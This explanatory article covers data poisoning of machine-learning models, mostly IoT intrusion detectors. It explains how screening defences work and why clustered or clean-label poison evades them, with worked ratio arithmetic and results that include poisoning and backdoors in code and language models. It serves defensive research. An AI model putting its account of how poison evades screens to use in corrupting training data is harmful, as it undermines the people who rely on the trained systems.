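# Screening training data for poison, and how far clean data must outnumber it

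## Poisoned training data, screening and how the ratio is counted

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some examples so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. One defence is to screen the data before training and remove whatever looks tampered with. How well the attack and the defence work depends partly on how much clean data accompanies the poison, which researchers count in several ways that are easy to confuse.

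Most research on poisoning concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. One such program is an intrusion detector for the Internet of Things (IoT), the cameras, door locks, sensors and other devices that send data over a network. Each training example, or observation, describes a piece of traffic as a row of numbers, called features, plus a label (normal or attack). During training the program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels as closely as possible, and it can then label traffic it has never seen. In *Robustness Evaluations of Sustainable Machine Learning Models against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Dunn, Moustafa and Turnbull (2020) built such detectors from two public collections of network traffic and poisoned the training labels at increasing rates. They concluded that accuracy and attack detection fall unless normal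 observations greatly outnumber poisoned ones.

Ordinary training assumes the labels are correct, so a detector is only as good as the route its data took. In IoT networks that route is long and poorly guarded. The devices are cheap, many never receive updates, and they communicate over Zigbee, Bluetooth and niche protocols. Most of the processing happens in the cloud, where, as Dunn and colleagues note, outsiders know little about the models or their safeguards. Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, add that traffic from such a mix of devices varies enough for small changes to the training data to go undetected by conventional checks.

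Each round of retraining increases the exposure to poisoned data because it lets new data in. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) gives an example from industrial plants, where operators often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during that period, and the detector then treats the real attack as normal operation.

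### What attackers can do, and what they want

An attacker's options depend on their access to the training data. Someone who can change only the labels can flip them, marking attack traffic as normal or normal traffic as an attack. Someone with no access to the stored data can still inject new examples, and someone with full access can also alter the features.

For IoT, injection looks like the easiest of these. *DÏoT* (2018), which presents a system that learns the normal behaviour of household devices, explains that a compromised device that has so far escaped notice can forge packets. The system then learns from them, so the attacker doesn't have to break into a database. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) lets the attacker add points but not change existing ones for much the same reason, since systems collect new data all the time and changing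 old records means compromising the system first.

Label flips can be random or targeted. Dunn and colleagues shuffled their records and used a script to flip the labels of a set percentage. *Cross Device Federated Intrusion Detector for Early Stage Botnet Propagation in IoT* (2023) describes a more deliberate method, in which the researchers found that port 23 was the most common source port among the malicious records and relabelled every packet from that port as benign on one participating device. Random flips spread the damage thinly over all traffic, while the port-23 flips all push the model towards missing malicious traffic from that port.

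In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters an example's features while its label stays correct. NIST cites malware classification, where anyone may submit a file to a threat intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns the label, so the submitter controls only the file.

Sources disagree about how hard label flips are to catch. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoned IoT detectors, calls them particularly difficult for conventional input validation because the feature values don't change. Wulnye and colleagues rate flipping as the easiest to catch of the four kinds of poisoning they compare, provided that someone validates the labels carefully. They rate feature changes that make malicious traffic resemble normal traffic as hard to catch. Both views can be right, because checking that feature values fall within a sensible range can't detect a flip, but comparing the label with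 the features might.

Aims differ as well. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, distinguish three:

- Indiscriminate poisoning raises the error on everything, until the detector is useless. Security researchers also call this an availability attack.
- Targeted poisoning causes errors on particular inputs, such as the traffic of one piece of malware.
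- Backdoor poisoning plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Any traffic carrying, say, an odd packet length would then pass as normal.

The attacker's aim affects both how visible the poisoning is and how much poison the attack needs. Indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in routine performance figures, according to NIST, but targeted and backdoor poisoning mostly do not. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, explain that a targeted attack changes the answer on as little as one input, and a backdoor has no effect on test data that lacks the trigger, so overall accuracy looks fine in both cases. NIST says that label flipping may take a large percentage of the training set to cause a general loss of accuracy, but that several mislabelled examples can be enough to teach a model one wrong answer. The amount of poison a data set can bear therefore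 depends on the attacker's aim, and an experiment that measures only overall accuracy reveals little about targeted errors or backdoors.

### Poisoned, faulty, clean and trusted

Even without an attacker, annotators mislabel records, sensors fail, files contain duplicates, and traffic patterns drift over the years. Poison differs from these problems because an attacker coordinates it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) observe that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, as natural noise does. An attacker can place the poisoned points close together, so that each has near neighbours and looks ordinary to any test for isolated points.

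*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance the US NSA wrote with the FBI and other agencies, says that, as a rule of thumb, a slow decline in a running system's performance suggests drift and an abrupt change suggests an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but a patient attacker can get round it. In the "boiling frog" attack that Dunn and colleagues describe, the attacker adds poisoned points just inside the limit of what the defender accepts, moving that limit a little at a time over several weeks.

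The distinction between clean and trusted data matters more for the arithmetic. An observation is clean if no attacker has tampered with it, whether or not anyone has checked it, and trusted if somebody has verified that it is clean. In a typical data set, almost all observations are clean but hardly any are trusted. For example, if one record in twenty is poisoned, the other nineteen are clean, but nobody knows which ones they are.

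Many defences need a reference set of trusted examples, but in practice those examples are only presumed clean. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested what happens when that presumption is wrong. One image-screening tool caught 99.95% of the poison when all 100 of its reference images were clean. With one poisoned image among the 100, it caught 3.11%, far worse than random deletion.

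Having people inspect the data does not make it trusted either. In the same work, human inspectors beat software at spotting images with changed labels, but did about as well as chance when only the features had changed. Han and colleagues, citing that experiment, report that 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of this feature-only poison. The inspectors' advantage on changed labels may not carry over to IoT data, because anyone can spot a cat labeled as a dog, but few people can tell that a row of 43 numbers records an attack.

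"Clean" also differs from "normal", which describes the traffic rather than whether anyone has tampered with the record. An untouched record of a real attack is clean, but it becomes poisoned if somebody relabels it as normal.

### Where screening comes in

Screening, also called data validation or sanitization, means checking training data before learning and removing, correcting or setting aside what looks poisoned. Koh and colleagues formalise a version in which the defender scores every training point by how anomalous it looks, discards the points above a threshold, and trains on the rest. The defender has to compute those scores from the contaminated data, so the attacker has some influence over the screen as well as the model.

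Cinà and colleagues sort defences into six families, one of which is screening the training data. Another, robust training, leaves suspect examples in and changes the learning procedure so that a few of them cannot affect the result much, for instance by training many models on separate portions of the data and combining their predictions by vote. Other families look for a backdoor in the finished model or try to remove one. eCampusOntario's *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, a chapter of an open textbook, explains that screening requires access to the training data, and sometimes a clean validation set, but leaves the learning algorithm alone, whereas robust training works only for a defender who controls the training. The NSA advises sanitizing the data before every training or fine-tuning run, which makes sense if each retraining gives attackers a new chance to introduce poison.

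The word "detection" is ambiguous here because both the intrusion detector and the screen detect something. The detection rate is the share of network attacks that the trained detector recognises. A screen's catch rate is the share of poisoned observations that it removes, and its false removal rate is the share of clean observations that it removes by mistake. A screen can have a high catch rate while the detector trained on its output has a low detection rate, for example because the screen also removed most of the genuine attack records.

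### Scoring the detector

Suppose that a trained detector judges 1,000 test records, of which 300 are attacks and 700 are normal traffic.

| | Flagged as attack | Passed as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (300) | 270 true positives (TP) | 30 false negatives (FN) |
| Normal (700) | 35 false positives (FP) | 665 true negatives (TN) |

IoT studies commonly report four figures from such a table:

- Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 935/1,000 = 93.5%.
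- Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks: TP / (TP + FP) = 270/305 = 88.5%.
- Detection rate, also called recall, the share of attacks that raise an alarm: TP / (TP + FN) = 270/300 = 90%.
- False positive rate, the share of normal traffic that raises an alarm: FP / (FP + TN) = 35/700 = 5%.

Each of these figures can be misleading on its own. A detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100% and its accuracy is 30%. One that flags nothing has 70% accuracy but misses every attack. All four figures also depend on the test records being labeled correctly.

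Dunn and colleagues describe true positives as correctly classified legitimate traffic, but their definitions of precision and detection rate work only if attacks are the positive class, as in the table above.

### Rate, ratio and number

The poisoning rate, *e*, is the number of poisoned observations divided by the size of the whole training set. In a set of *N* observations, *eN* are poisoned and (1 − *e*)*N* are clean, so the clean-to-poisoned ratio is

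(1 − *e*) / *e*.

A ratio of *r* clean observations to 1 poisoned one means a poisoning rate of 1/(1 + *r*). The relation is far from linear. Raising the rate from 5% to 10% lowers *r* by 10, while raising it from 20% to 30% lowers *r* by less than 2.

Some papers divide the number of poisoned points by the number of clean points only. Steinhardt and colleagues add ε*n* poisoned points to *n* clean ones, and Koh and colleagues count the same way. The ratio of clean to poisoned data is then 1/ε, and "30% poisoned data" makes up 0.3/1.3, or 23.1%, of what the model trains on. At 30%, this convention gives 3.3 clean points per poisoned one, while dividing by the whole training set gives 2.3. At 3%, which both papers also use, the difference is negligible.

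| Stated figure | Ratio, if a share of the whole set | Ratio, if a share of the clean data | Poisoned records, if a share of 322,730 in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 20 to 1 | about 16,100 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 10 to 1 | about 32,300 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 5 to 1 | about 64,500 |
| 30% | 2.3 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | about 96,800 |

The last column uses the training portion, 70%, of the 461,043 records in ToN_IoT, one of the two collections that Dunn and colleagues used.

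*FedMADE* (2024) studies poisoning in federated learning, in which many devices each train a local model and a server combines the results. It reports the percentage of compromised devices, from 5% to 40%, rather than the percentage of poisoned records. Converting one to the other requires knowing how much data each device sends and how much of it is poisoned. Suppose 5 devices in 100 are compromised and all 100 send equal amounts of data. If the compromised devices flip every label, 5% of the records are poisoned. If they flip only the labels on their attack records, and those make up a tenth of their traffic, the figure is 0.5%.

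Rate and ratio express the same fact but suit different questions. An inspector can use the rate to estimate what a random sample will contain: at 5%, a hundred records will include about five poisoned ones, and at 0.01% they will almost certainly include none. The ratio is the number of clean examples that counteract each poisoned one during learning. Neither shows how many poisoned examples the attacker has to produce. Han and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of some 400 million captioned images from the web, by buying expired internet domains. At that rate, the ratio is 9,999 to 1, and the attacker would control about 40,000 images, more than twice the number of poisoned records in ToN_IoT at 5%.

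The NSA recommends adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, provided there are only a few of them. Doubling the clean data raises the ratio of clean to poisoned examples from 19 to 1 to 38 to 1, but doesn't change the number of poisoned examples. This should help a good deal if the damage depends on the ratio, but may not help at all if it depends on the number. Dilution could even make screening harder, since NIST reports that sanitization against backdoors works better when the poison is a relatively large fraction of the data.

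## Screening that uses only the suspect data

A defender without trusted examples has to judge the data by a standard that the poison has already shifted. The size of that shift often depends on the ratio of clean to poisoned data. The screens below differ in how they score an observation and in the assumptions about the poison on which the score is based.

### Checks on single records

The checks that take the least computation use no statistics. A schema check rejects a record with a missing field, or with text where a number belongs. A range check rejects impossible values, such as a humidity of 130% or a packet of negative length. Each record passes or fails, and the limits come from the device's specification, so poison can't change them. Koh and colleagues used such limits in their experiments: a pixel's brightness had to lie between 0 and 1, and a word count had to be a whole number.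 These checks catch only poison that breaks the rules for format or range, so they miss label flips and can miss packets forged by a working device.

A duplicate check looks for identical or nearly identical records, on the assumption that an attacker repeats a few records many times. Koh and colleagues point out that adding a little random variation to the copies gets them past a check for exact repeats. The check also flags legitimate sensor data, because a thermometer sends the same reading thousands of times when the temperature is steady.

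Builders of very large data sets already run these checks, mostly for quality. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reports that the makers of LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images, dropped broken files and duplicates. Removing near-copies shrank the uncurated pool for the vision model DINOv2 by 10 to 20%. The paper still identifies several ways poison could enter such pipelines, since the material comes from unvetted sources.

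### Distance from the centre

The simplest statistical screen scores each record *x* by ‖*x* − *μ*‖, its straight-line distance from the centroid *μ* of its class. The centroid is the average of each feature over all records with that label. The screen is based on the idea that poison close to ordinary data can't change the model much, so harmful poison has to lie far out. The problem is that both the centroid and the standard deviation, the usual yardstick for "far", come from the contaminated data.

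An example with one feature shows how much this matters. Suppose that every clean temperature reading is 20 and every poisoned one is 40, with a poisoning rate of *e*. Then

mean = 20 + 20*e*

standard deviation = 20√(*e*(1 − *e*))

The z-score of a reading is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. For the poison it is

(40 − 20 − 20*e*) / (20√(*e*(1 − *e*))) = √((1 − *e*) / *e*),

which is exactly the square root of the clean-to-poisoned ratio. The gap of 20 degrees has cancelled out. Poison at 4,000 degrees would get the same z-score as poison at 40, because moving it outwards stretches the standard deviation in proportion.

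| Poisoning rate | Clean-to-poisoned ratio | z-score of the poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 2.3 to 1 | 1.5 |

A common rule of thumb, the three-sigma rule, flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Here it catches all the poison when poison makes up 5% of the data, and none when it makes up 10%. It fails whenever the ratio of clean to poisoned data is 9 to 1 or lower.

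Clean readings vary in practice, which lowers the poison's z-score and makes it harder to detect. If the clean readings have a standard deviation of *s*, and the poison makes up a fraction *e* of the data and sits at a distance *d* from their average, the poison's z-score is the square root of the ratio of clean to poisoned readings, divided by √(1 + *s*²/(*ed*²)). With *s* = 2 and *d* = 20, the score at 5% poison drops from 4.4 to 4.0. More generally, Cantelli's inequality states that at most 1/(1 + *k*²) of any data set can lie *k* or more standard deviations above its mean. For *k* = 3 that is 10%, wherever the attacker puts the poison.

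Replacing the mean with the median fixes the rule. The median is the middle reading after sorting, so it stays at 20 as long as most readings are clean. The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their median. In the example it is zero, so the rule flags a reading of 40 at any cut-off. If more than half the readings are poisoned, the median becomes 40 and the rule flags the clean readings instead. No method can overcome this limit without outside information.

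With more realistic clean readings, spread in a bell curve around 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, the median rule's improvement over the mean is smaller but still large. The defender multiplies the median absolute deviation by 1.48 to put it on the same scale as a standard deviation. At 20% poison, a reading of 40 scores 7.0 by the median rule and just under 2 by the mean. At 40% poison, the scores are 3.1 and 1.2. The median score also rises with the poison's distance again, so at 40%, poison at 60 degrees would score 6.6.

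Koh and colleagues used the mean but avoided the standard deviation by removing the 5% of each class with the highest scores. In the thermometer example, poisoned readings score higher than clean ones until they make up half the data, so the three-sigma rule fails because of its cut-off, not its score. But removing a fixed 5% catches at most half the poison if 10% of the readings are poisoned, and discards 5% of good data if none are.

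### Other scores for ordinary features

Distance from the centroid treats every feature alike, including those irrelevant to the classification. The "slab" rule measures distance only along the line that joins the two class centroids, *μ*₁ and *μ*₂. Its score for a record in class *y* is |(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) · (*x* − *μ*ᵧ)|, and the records it accepts lie between two parallel planes, hence the name. The assumption is that poison does damage by shifting records along this line. If attacks differ from normal traffic mainly in packet rate, an unusual packet rate raises the score much more than an unusual port number does. Koh and colleagues note that poison equal to 30% of the clean data can substantially change the line's direction, whereas the accepted sphere around a centroid is harder to disturb.

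Another screen measures the distance from each record to its *k*-th nearest neighbour (*k* = 5 in their tests) and removes the records with the largest distances. It assumes that poisoned records are isolated. In the thermometer example, a single reading of 40 stands out because its nearest neighbours are 20 degrees away. But if there are six such readings, each is at distance zero from its fifth-nearest neighbour, even in a set of a million. Detection therefore depends on how many poisoned records resemble one another, and adding clean data doesn't help.

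The loss screen trains a model on the whole suspect set and scores each example by its training loss, which is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe a version that doesn't need an estimate of the poisoning rate. They sort the examples by the probability the model gives the recorded label, remove those below the point where it rises most steeply, retrain on the rest, and repeat until the result settles. The method assumes that the clean majority is large enough to teach the model the right labels and that the model hasn't memorised the wrong ones, so they stopped training early to limit memorisation. On seven data sets with up to 10% poison, the method at least halved the error rates of earlier screens, though the training sets held only 100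 to 300 examples each.

Loss does not reliably identify some kinds of clean-label poison. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that dropping the examples with the highest loss or the lowest model confidence removed more clean images and missed the poisoned images that made the attack work. When they trained an image classifier from scratch, only about 8% of the 500 poisoned images, or roughly 40, were responsible for the attack's success. A filter that caught 90% of the poisoned images could still miss all of these.

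The subspace screen relies on features tending to move together. Traffic with more packets usually has more bytes, for instance, so records with dozens of features may vary in only a few independent ways. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds those main directions, and a record's score is the length of the part they don't explain, ‖(*I* − *BB*ᵀ)*x*‖, where *x* is the record and the columns of *B* are the main directions. Koh and colleagues kept just enough directions to leave 5% of the total squared variation unexplained. The screen assumes that clean data follow the main directions and poison doesn't, so a record with many packets and hardly any bytes would score high. A large enough group of similar poisoned records can create a main direction of its own.

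To find flipped labels, the defender can compare each record's label with those of its nearest neighbours and remove the record if most of them disagree. This assumes that similar records belong to the same class and that most nearby labels are right. Suppose all the traffic in a region is really normal, labels are flipped at random, and the screen checks five neighbours per record. At a poisoning rate of 10%, three or more of the five neighbours have flipped labels only 0.9% of the time, so the screen catches 99.1% of the flips and wrongly removes 0.9% of the clean records. At 30%, it catches 84% and wrongly removes 16%. The screen can miss flips that target one kind of traffic. If an attacker relabels every packet from port 23 and those packets resemble one another, most of a flipped record's neighbours are flipped too, so their labels match its own.

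### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

A neural network converts each input into intermediate numbers, called activations, before giving its answer. Two screens from 2018, both designed for backdoors, look for poison in the activations instead of the raw features. In both, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it, records the activations at a late layer, and examines one class at a time.

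For spectral signatures, the defender subtracts the class's average activation from each example's, finds the direction *v* in which the class varies most, and scores each example by the square of its position along *v*:

score = ((*a* − *ā*) · *v*)²

This method removes the records with the highest scores. According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), it assumes that a shared trigger makes the poisoned examples more similar to each other than to clean members of the class, so the gap between the two groups becomes the main direction of variation. The subspace screen uses nearly the reverse logic and removes records that the main directions fail to explain.

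Activation clustering splits the examples in each class into two groups by their activations and treats the smaller group as poison. In the version described in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026), the defender compresses the activations to ten numbers per example, then finds the two groups with the k-means algorithm. Because k-means returns two groups even for a clean class, Tamang flags the smaller group only if it makes up at most 35% of the class. The method assumes that poison forms its own group and is clearly in the minority.

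Both methods depend on poisoned examples having something in common, which is also what lets poison pass a nearest-neighbour distance check. A defender could reasonably run a distance check alongside either method.

### What a screen does to the ratio

Suppose that a screen has a catch rate of *t* and a false removal rate of *f*. It leaves a share 1 − *f* of the clean observations and a share 1 − *t* of the poisoned ones, so it multiplies the clean-to-poisoned ratio by

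(1 − *f*) / (1 − *t*).

A screen that removes 90% of the poisoned records (*t* = 0.9) and 5% of the clean ones (*f* = 0.05) multiplies the ratio of clean to poisoned records by 0.95/0.1 = 9.5, so a ratio of 19 to 1 becomes about 180 to 1. On the training portion of ToN_IoT at a 5% poisoning rate, this screen would cut the poisoned records from about 16,100 to 1,600 and the clean ones from about 306,600 to 291,300.

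The catch rate affects the ratio far more than the false removal rate does. Raising *t* to 0.99 increases the factor from 9.5 to 95, while cutting *f* to 0.005 increases it only to 9.95. If *t* equals *f*, the ratio doesn't change, which makes random deletion a useful baseline. One of the six defences in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned language-model data, is a control that removes 10% of the samples at random.

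A screen that misses the poison can lower the ratio of clean to poisoned data. If a set has 33 clean observations per poisoned one, and a screen removes a fixed 5% of the set without catching any poison, fewer than 32 clean observations remain per poisoned one.

However, *t* varies with the ratio of clean data to poison. In the thermometer example, the three-sigma rule catches all of the poison at a ratio of 19 to 1 and none at 9 to 1. Screens like this one improve the ratio most when it is already high, so they may not help a data set that badly needs cleaning.

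*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) tests a clustering screen on recordings of spoken commands, where the attacker's trigger was an added sound such as a clap or a whistle. In most scenarios the screen removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings, and it never removed more than 8% of the clean ones. The ratio of clean to poisoned recordings therefore rose by a factor of at least 46 in those scenarios. But a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply, and even removing 99% of the poison left 54 poisoned recordings.

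### How much of the removed data is poison

The same screen can look precise or hopeless depending on how much poison there is to find. Of everything it removes, the share that is really poison is

*te* / (*te* + *f*(1 − *e*)).

The table applies the same rates as before, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, to 100,000 records.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned records removed | Clean records removed | Share of removals that are poison |
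|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27,000 | 3,500 | 89% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

In the removed pile, the number of poisoned records per clean one is *t*/*f*, here 18, divided by the dataset's clean-to-poisoned ratio. The pile is therefore half poison when clean records outnumber poisoned ones 18 to 1, and mostly clean above that ratio. If 0.1% of the records are poisoned, someone who inspects the removals to confirm an attack has to read about 56 for each poisoned one. The clean records removed by mistake are the unusual ones, which in network data may include the rare attacks that the detector most needs to learn.

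In an experiment on code, a scanner's alarms were more often correct when more of the data was poisoned. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, poisoned a set of 1,200 programming examples by replacing safe Python code with versions that contained security holes, then ran Semgrep, a scanner that matches code against known unsafe patterns. At a 5% poisoning rate, Semgrep caught 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and flagged 80 clean ones, so 30% of its alarms were correct. At 20%, it caught 149 of 240 and flagged 38 clean ones, so 80% were correct. The catch rate hardly changed, from 58% to 62%. The share of clean examples flagged fell from 7% to 4%, but even if it had stayed at 7%, about 69% of the alarms at the higher poisoning rate would have been correct. Semgrep flagged 91 examples when none were poisoned.

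Improta says detection quality improves with the poisoning rate. For Semgrep, the improvement comes mostly from how the scores are calculated when more of the data is poisoned, because the scanner applies fixed rules to each example separately.

### The 2018 test of five screens

Koh and colleagues tested five screens against an attacker who plans for them: distance to the centroid, the slab rule, distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, training loss, and distance from the main subspace. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, a clean-to-poison ratio of 33 to 1. Each screen then removed the highest-scoring 5% of each class, which was in principle enough to remove all the poison. The defender trained a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, on the remaining data.

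None of the five screens stopped the attacks. On Enron, a collection of legitimate and spam emails, the share of test emails that the classifier got wrong rose from 3% to 24%. On IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. These results are for the screen that did best against each attack, since an attack counted as successful only if it raised the error against all five. The Enron attack used about 124 poisoned emails alongside 4,137 clean ones.

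Earlier attacks did much worse, and none of those the team tried got past the screens. A good test result for a screen is therefore hard to interpret unless the attacker knew the screen was there.

In general, the new attacks succeed because poisoned points that support one another look normal. They have close neighbours, a model trained on them tends to fit them, and the main directions of variation shift to include them. Dropping the neighbour and subspace screens from the test would not have changed the result. The centroid screen remained essential because, without a limit on distance, a few extreme points can do unlimited damage.

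The attacker had the advantage of knowing the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. When the defender used a training procedure the attacker had not expected, the loss screen prevented much of the damage. Results also varied between data sets. Error rose from 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish but barely changed on handwritten 1s and 7s. Koh and colleagues suspect that data with many features and poorly separated classes are easier to attack, and the Enron data set has more features than emails.

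The ratio of poison to clean data also mattered on the handwritten digits. An earlier attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, with poison equal to 30% of the clean data instead of 3%, raised the error by 39 percentage points, partly by shifting the centroids until the slab rule stopped working.

The experiment is eight years old and used linear classifiers on small data sets, so its error figures are no guide to those of a modern neural network. The warning about attackers who anticipate the screen is less dated.

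### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Screens still work well against fairly crude backdoors. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that data sanitization and activation-based filters are effective against many attacks that change labels and stamp the same visible patch on every poisoned image. These methods struggle when the trigger differs from image to image. Tamang's test on chest X-rays used an attack of the easier kind, with a small white square as the trigger, and activation clustering caught over 99% of the poisoned images at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

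The same square and the same code gave a very different result on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten equally sized classes. AUROC, in the last column, is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Poisoning rate, whole set | Poison within the target class | Clustering catch rate | Spectral AUROC |
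|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 92% | 0.93 |
| 5% | 33% | 96% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.55 |

At 10% poison, the backdoor worked on 97% of the images that contained the trigger, and both screens missed it, probably because poison made up so much of the target class (second column). The attacker relabelled all the poisoned images as one class, so clean images outnumbered poisoned ones 9 to 1 in the whole set but only equalled them in that class. Clustering flags a group only if it makes up 35% of the class or less. At 5% poison overall, the poisoned group was just under that limit, and at 10% it was well over. In the X-ray data the target class was larger to begin with, so 10% poison overall came to only 28% of the class.

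Tamang cautiously explains the clustering failure this way but doesn't explain the spectral one. The thermometer example suggests a possible explanation. If clean and poisoned examples are equally numerous, both groups are equally far from their shared average. The spectral score squares that distance, so it can't separate them. At 5% the class held two clean images per poisoned one, which would leave a visible but smaller difference, and the AUROC did fall in between. This is a guess from a one-dimensional example, though it fits the order of the results.

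A stated poisoning rate can mislead when a screen works on only part of the data. In *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), a test of spectral signatures and activation clustering used an attack with a 10% poisoning rate, but the pool given to the screens held 592 poisoned samples and up to 3,000 clean ones, for a rate of 16.5%. The number of samples the spectral screen removed also depended on the pool's rate.

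A real defender wouldn't know either rate. According to *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), researchers often fix the poisoning rate in advance when they use spectral signatures, which makes their settings impractical outside the laboratory. Scoring along fewer directions works better when more of the data is poisoned. The study suggests comparing the model's test performance with published results and assuming a low rate if there is no marked difference.

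Poison without a trigger is even harder to detect. Improta's insecure code examples had no common marker, and spectral signatures did badly on them. In the best case, with a 20% poisoning rate and the CodeT5+ model, the screen caught a quarter of the poison, and half of what it flagged was clean. By the formula above, that improves the ratio of clean to poisoned data only from 4 to 1 to 5 to 1. Activation clustering flagged anywhere from 1% to 61% of a clean data set, depending on the model and the clustering method. Tamang saw less variation on clean CIFAR-10 images, where two of five otherwise identical training runs led to about 3% false flags and the other three led to none.

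*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) contains the most relevant recent test for security data, using programs that learn to recognise malware. Poisoned files made up 3.7% of the training set, or about one for every 26 clean files, and each screen removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attack success rate is the share of chosen files that the trained detectors misclassified, averaged over eight detectors.

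| Screen | Success rate, labels from one antivirus product | Success rate, labels from 13 products combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 92.1% |
| Sphere and slab | 90.4% | 86.2% |
| Training loss | 88.5% | 82.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 86.7% |

The study's explanation, already familiar in 2018, is that the poisoned files are valid programs that resemble normal ones in the features the detectors use, while the detectors are designed to find outliers, unusual losses or a common trigger. Overall performance on clean test files hardly changed, as is usual with targeted poisoning.

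Screening also works poorly on text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried three anomaly detectors for text, plus a language model that judged the quality of each example. The cut-off for the anomaly scores flagged 2% of the examples, which matched the true poisoning rate, a figure the defender normally wouldn't know. Most configurations caught no poisoned examples, whereas deleting 2% of the data at random would have caught about two.

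Newer filters can do much better than older ones on the same data. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares a new filter for data that combines images and text with three other filters on 19 poisoned data sets. The new filter's catch rate was at least 90% on every set, while the others averaged 47%, 37% and 7%. Because results vary this much, one filter's success or failure is weak evidence about how well others will work.

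Knowing more about an attack may not be enough to stop it. *Phantom Transfer* tested defences both when the defender was looking for poisoning in general and when the defender knew the exact mechanism and target. It concluded that poisoning can survive defences that work on the data alone.

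## Screening against a set of trusted examples

A small set of trusted examples gives the defender a standard that the poison hasn't shifted. In the thermometer example, clean readings average 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, so the average of 20 verified readings will almost always fall within a degree of the true average. A poisoned reading of 40 is then about 10 standard deviations from the average, whether poison makes up 1% or 60% of the remaining data. Without trusted readings, that distance dropped below 2 standard deviations at 20% poison, and even the median rule failed once more than half the readings were poisoned.

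Using a trusted set introduces two new ratios. One compares trusted with untrusted data and measures how much checking the defender must do. The other compares clean with poisoned examples inside the trusted set, since the checking may have missed some poison. If a defender sets aside 1,000 examples out of 50,000 and 10 of them are poisoned, there are 49 untrusted examples for each trusted one, and the trusted set has 99 clean examples for each poisoned one. Neither ratio measures how much poison is in the other 49,000 examples.

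### Training with and without the suspect data

A defender can use trusted data to measure how a suspect record affects a model. The defender trains a model on a small trusted set, adds the record, trains again, and compares the two models on held-out trusted data. If accuracy drops markedly, the defender rejects the record. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) proposed this method under the name "reject on negative impact", or RONI.

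The goal was to protect SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from the messages its users receive. The attacker sends emails containing an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. After training on these as spam, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. Adding 101 such emails to 10,000 normal ones made the filter useless, at a clean-to-poisoned ratio of 99 to 1. When the attacker instead sent 204 emails built from words common on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, clean emails outnumbered poisoned ones 49 to 1, but the poisoned emails contained 6.4 times as many words as the clean ones.

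In these experiments, the team gave RONI a base of only 20 messages, tested on 50 more, and repeated the test five times. A small base makes a single message's effect easier to see, because it is one of 21 messages rather than one of 10,001. But a 50-message test measures accuracy in steps of two percentage points, so poison that does only a little damage per message is hard to see. Each dictionary email does a lot of damage, and Nelson and colleagues found that RONI greatly reduced the effect of the dictionary attack.

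Dunn and colleagues consider RONI far less vulnerable than outlier removal to the "boiling frog" attack, but complex to configure and run. They also note that its inventors tested it only on spam, and that it may discard useful data. The computation required is another problem for IoT, since RONI retrains the model at least once per record, or over 322,000 times for the training portion of ToN_IoT. RONI also measures only accuracy on ordinary data, so it should miss backdoors.

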